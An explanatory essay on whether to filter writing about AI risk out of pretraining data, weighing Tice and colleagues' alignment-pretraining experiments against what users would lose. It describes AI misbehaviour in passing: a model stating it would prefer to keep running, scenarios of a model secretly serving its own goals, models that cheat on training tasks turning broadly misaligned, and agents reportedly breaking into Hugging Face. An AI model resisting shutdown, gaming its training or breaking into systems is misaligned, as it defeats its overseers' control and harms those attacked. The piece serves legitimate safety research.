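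Early evidence suggested that writing about AI risk could affect models trained on it. One reader of TurnTrout's essay pointed to Anthropic's published account of Claude 4. An early version of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken company from Anthropic's own experiments on misaligned AI, as though it had really been involved in the model's training. The essay also cites an analysis of which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The top result was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But another reader noticed that the next result was a scene about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model can also learn about self-preservation from stories about people, which nobody proposes filtering out.

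An older proposal had a different aim, which was to make it harder for a misaligned model to deceive its developers. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 for removing research on machine learning and alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) from training data, according to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey of the idea's history. He reasoned that the model would then know little about itself or its developers' precautions. He expected large safety gains with almost no loss of general capability, partly because this research is a tiny fraction of the training data.

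Millidge wanted the model to be ignorant, whereas for TurnTrout ignorance was only a side effect. When readers objected that a capable model would eventually find out about deception anyway, TurnTrout replied that this didn't matter to his argument, because he was worried about training that repeatedly associates AI with deceiving people. If he is right, a developer might be able to weaken that association without removing the facts.

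### Testing whether models imitate what they read

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their AI-related text. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most AI discourse and repeated other documents to replace the lost text. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the invented documents making up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents the AIs chose the harmful action, and in the other's they behaved well, often after considering and rejecting the harmful action. The documents imitated formats such as research papers, news articles, lectures and film summaries.

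The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article and podcast questions but not the textbook ones, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The models answered every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, because small models tend to favour one answer position.

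The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. For the results after post-training, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last column is the average score on seven tests of general ability, also after post-training.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after post-training | General ability |
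|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 48% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 45% |
| Filtered, with good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% | 47% |

Filtering cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions, and good examples cut them by 36. Both also reduced misaligned choices on the textbook questions. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included more than 100,000 safety examples. This left the filtered model about six points better than the unfiltered one, and the model with good examples about 25 points better.

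The bad examples made the model slightly worse at first, as the imitation theory predicts, but after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has seen often, much as models trained partly on 4chan were easier to make polite. But when the researchers added the bad examples only towards the end of training, the model still chose the misaligned option more often than the unfiltered one after post-training, at 42% or 43% of the time. Nobody has a good explanation for these differences, so it would be rash to assume that removing text about misbehaving AI always improves behaviour.

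### How far the result can be trusted

The test measures which of two options a small model selects, and a model that selects the right one may still misbehave during a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not capable enough for more realistic tests. A full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, so they trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their safety post-training mostly addressed misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content. Post-training against deception and power-seeking might have further reduced the differences between the models.

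Other models have done about as well on this test without Tice and colleagues' filter or invented documents. Given the same instruction, OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size as theirs, chose the misaligned option on 8% of the article questions, and OLMo 3 did so on 13%. Both models differ from Tice and colleagues' in many other ways.

The good examples probably worked partly because they resembled the test. The researchers also tried rewriting old novels to include a good AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal AI companion, but this helped much less, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. Good examples also didn't protect the models from the effects of later training on subtly harmful medical, financial or sporting advice. After that training, all four of the main versions became misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Training on harmless programming and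 multiple-choice questions left the scores roughly unchanged.

Filtering lowered the average score by only about one point on seven general tests, which mostly covered school subjects, common sense, maths, trivia and following instructions. That is consistent with Millidge's expectation that filtering would do almost no harm, but *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* points out that the researchers did not test understanding of alignment theory, where any loss would probably be concentrated. As with biology, the general average could hide a large loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how badly the filtered model would answer questions about AI.

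### What people would lose in conversation

Tice and colleagues used a word list that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Some terms were enough to flag a page on their own, including "OpenAI", "large language models" and "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models. Others counted only in pairs, such as a word for an intelligent machine with a word like "kills". Such a list would remove a page warning that a robot lawnmower kills hedgehogs, and it might also remove a page about electrical transformers. The researchers deliberately removed too much because they wanted a clean experiment, and they consider the list unsuitable for a real product.

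A more precise filter would keep the text about lawnmowers but would still remove much of what people want to know. The list also flagged a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and an essay on kinds of AI that developers should avoid. Both could help an official preparing for a hearing on AI or a student writing about autonomous weapons. A parent might ask whether a companion chatbot could manipulate a teenager, and a good answer depends on knowing how such systems have misbehaved before.

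Users also ask AI assistants about AI assistants. Someone who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot's legal advice needs to know that language models invent court cases. A model that had read almost nothing about language models might not mention this, and if it behaved like the models without medical knowledge, it would probably still give a confident answer.

In an online discussion of the study's first version, one author gave a similar reason for not expecting to recommend filtering. The author expected filtered models to understand AI dramatically less well, which could hinder the use of AI in alignment research and leave policymakers and the public with worse advice about the risks of building very powerful systems. Another author, Kyle O'Brien, who also led the study of filtering biological threats, has since written that good examples worked so much better that "we did not make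 filtering a central recommendation of the paper".

The advice could also be biased. A developer that filters out real accounts of misbehaving AI and adds invented accounts of well-behaved AI changes the evidence the model learns from about AI systems. If a user asks whether an AI has ever deceived its developers, the model might say no and cite an experiment that never took place. Adding invented accounts without filtering out real ones carries some of this risk too, since many of Tice and colleagues' documents were written as research papers or news. Tice and colleagues don't report testing for it. Users would have particular reason to object if the developer were an AI company with a commercial interest in how people see the risks.

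Safety researchers would lose a tool as well as a source of information. O'Brien describes substantial help from Claude Fable in his work. Raemon, a commenter on TurnTrout's essay, wanted to use moderately superhuman AI to align much more powerful systems, and couldn't see how such an AI would do that without knowing how alignment can fail. Millidge had anticipated this objection and suggested training a model without the research, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching the research to a specialised version. That might work for researchers, but it needs a second model, and the official and the parent would still be using the first one.

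Search could restore some of the missing facts, and it would conflict less with the reason for removal when the topic is AI risk. A filter meant to block nerve-agent recipes has failed if someone finds one through the assistant. But letting the assistant read a news report about a misbehaving AI to answer a question may not undermine TurnTrout's aim, because he doubts that text supplied during a conversation influences a model's behaviour as strongly as training does. Nobody seems to have tested filtering combined with search. As with other removed topics, the assistant would also have trouble judging search results on a subject it barely knows.

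Knowing less about AI risk might even make a model behave worse. A filter would remove much of the text that explains why people object to some action by an AI. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test before post-training, and the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. They think the filtered model was closer to guessing because it had little idea how an AI should behave. The result comes from only one questionnaire, and post-training removed most of the differences, but it fits the evidence from toxic text that a model may need to know a subject to handle it well.

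### Is heavy filtering still worth it?

By September 2026, some people were arguing that developers should filter a huge amount of AI discourse from training data, including safety research and stories about hostile AI, and add stories in which AIs help and protect people. They have a reasonable case. Assistants learn in post-training that they are AIs, so the AI characters in their training data are an obvious source for them to draw on. Habits from pretraining can also survive later training, and changing the data costs little compared with training a leading model. Advocates see the change as one of several imperfect protections rather than a solution to alignment, and think that even a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe would be valuable.

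The effect could also grow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a warning by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the text about such systems is much more negative. If that happened, results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model would understate the benefit of filtering.

But this case for heavy filtering covers the cost of changing the data and omits what users lose. Its advocates say people should keep discussing AI safety because stopping would slow progress. They don't explain how the parent, the official or the researcher would get a good answer from a model trained without that discussion. Many people now ask an assistant such questions, so protecting the public discussion isn't enough if the assistant knows little about it.

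The advocates also accept that adding good examples may matter more than filtering, and the experiment supports this. After post-training, with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, good examples alone reduced misaligned choices by 24 points, and good examples with filtering reduced them by 26. Without that instruction, the filtered version made misaligned choices slightly more often, at 16% compared with 13%. Tice and colleagues concluded that the extra benefit didn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

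Adding good examples is also easier to revise than filtering. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final model scored 9%, the same as when they added them throughout. A developer who dislikes the result can therefore try again from a copy of the model saved late in training, whereas restoring filtered text may require a new pretraining run.

The main doubt about this alternative is whether good examples remove misbehaviour or hide it. Qureshi describes experiments by the researcher Owain Evans, who diluted harmful training examples with good ones. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often misbehaved again in contexts like the one where they had learned to. In one case, a model trained on harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes for other food became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Gentic.news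 also summarises a speculative argument that a capable model might recognise the invented documents as fakes and react badly to them.

Evans's result is a good reason to test models in many unusual situations after adding examples to their training. It is a weaker reason to filter out writing about AI risk, because his models learned to misbehave from harmful examples in their training, not from reading about AI. Heavy filtering would be easier to justify if it prevented misbehaviour in realistic tasks where good examples and ordinary post-training had failed. Nobody has shown that yet, and the loss to users is fairly certain.

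### Removing less, or changing how the model learns it

A developer who wants to filter out writing about AI risk can limit the filter to a few technical documents. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be important for detailed discussions of how developers monitor their models, since a misaligned model might exploit them. Jerry Wei, who explained Anthropic's decision not to rely on filtering for weapons, also wouldn't rule it out for papers on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. He thought the tradeoff could be different for text with little dual use. An official needs to know that companies test their models and sometimes find problems, but rarely needs the exact details of a particular safeguard. The public would therefore lose little if only those details were removed. Safety researchers would lose more, but they could supply the papers when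 they needed help with them.

It won't always be clear what to remove. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the published investigations are detailed. O'Brien notes that without filtering, future models will train on these investigations, and says it is unclear how much that would help a misaligned model. The investigations are also among the best sources for journalists and legislators who want to understand what happened. A developer could keep the news coverage and leave out the most technical passages, and users would lose much less than if the whole subject were removed.

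A developer who worries that the model will imitate certain text can label that text instead of removing it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tested a version of this idea by labelling text as good or bad throughout pretraining. The model learns from both kinds, and the developer then prompts it to continue text with the good label. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* reports that this was roughly ten times as effective as various alternatives, although only for simple behaviours in small models. A developer could label stories about hostile AI in the same way, so that the assistant could still discuss HAL 9000 with a film student. A reader of TurnTrout's essay suggested adding comments to such stories, calling the outcome awful and describing what a good AI would do instead, though he found his own idea a little far-fetched.

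Developers could also give the assistant an identity that the alarming stories aren't about. Tice and colleagues added 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with a newly invented name, then told the model that it was that character. It chose fewer misaligned options than the unfiltered model, but did much worse than the model with direct examples of good behaviour. They ran this test on filtered data, so it doesn't show that the new name would protect a model trained on unfiltered data. The assistant would also have to recognise at some point that it is an AI, because users ask whether it is one.

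Developers can also change what bad behaviour implies to a model. Researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted on longer tasks. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the connection between this kind of cheating and being bad. The models still knew about cheating but had learned something different about what it meant.

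O'Brien's team has been trying a related method that uses training documents to explain away misbehaviour before it can shape the model's character. He reports modestly positive results so far but says the approach is "not production-ready yet".
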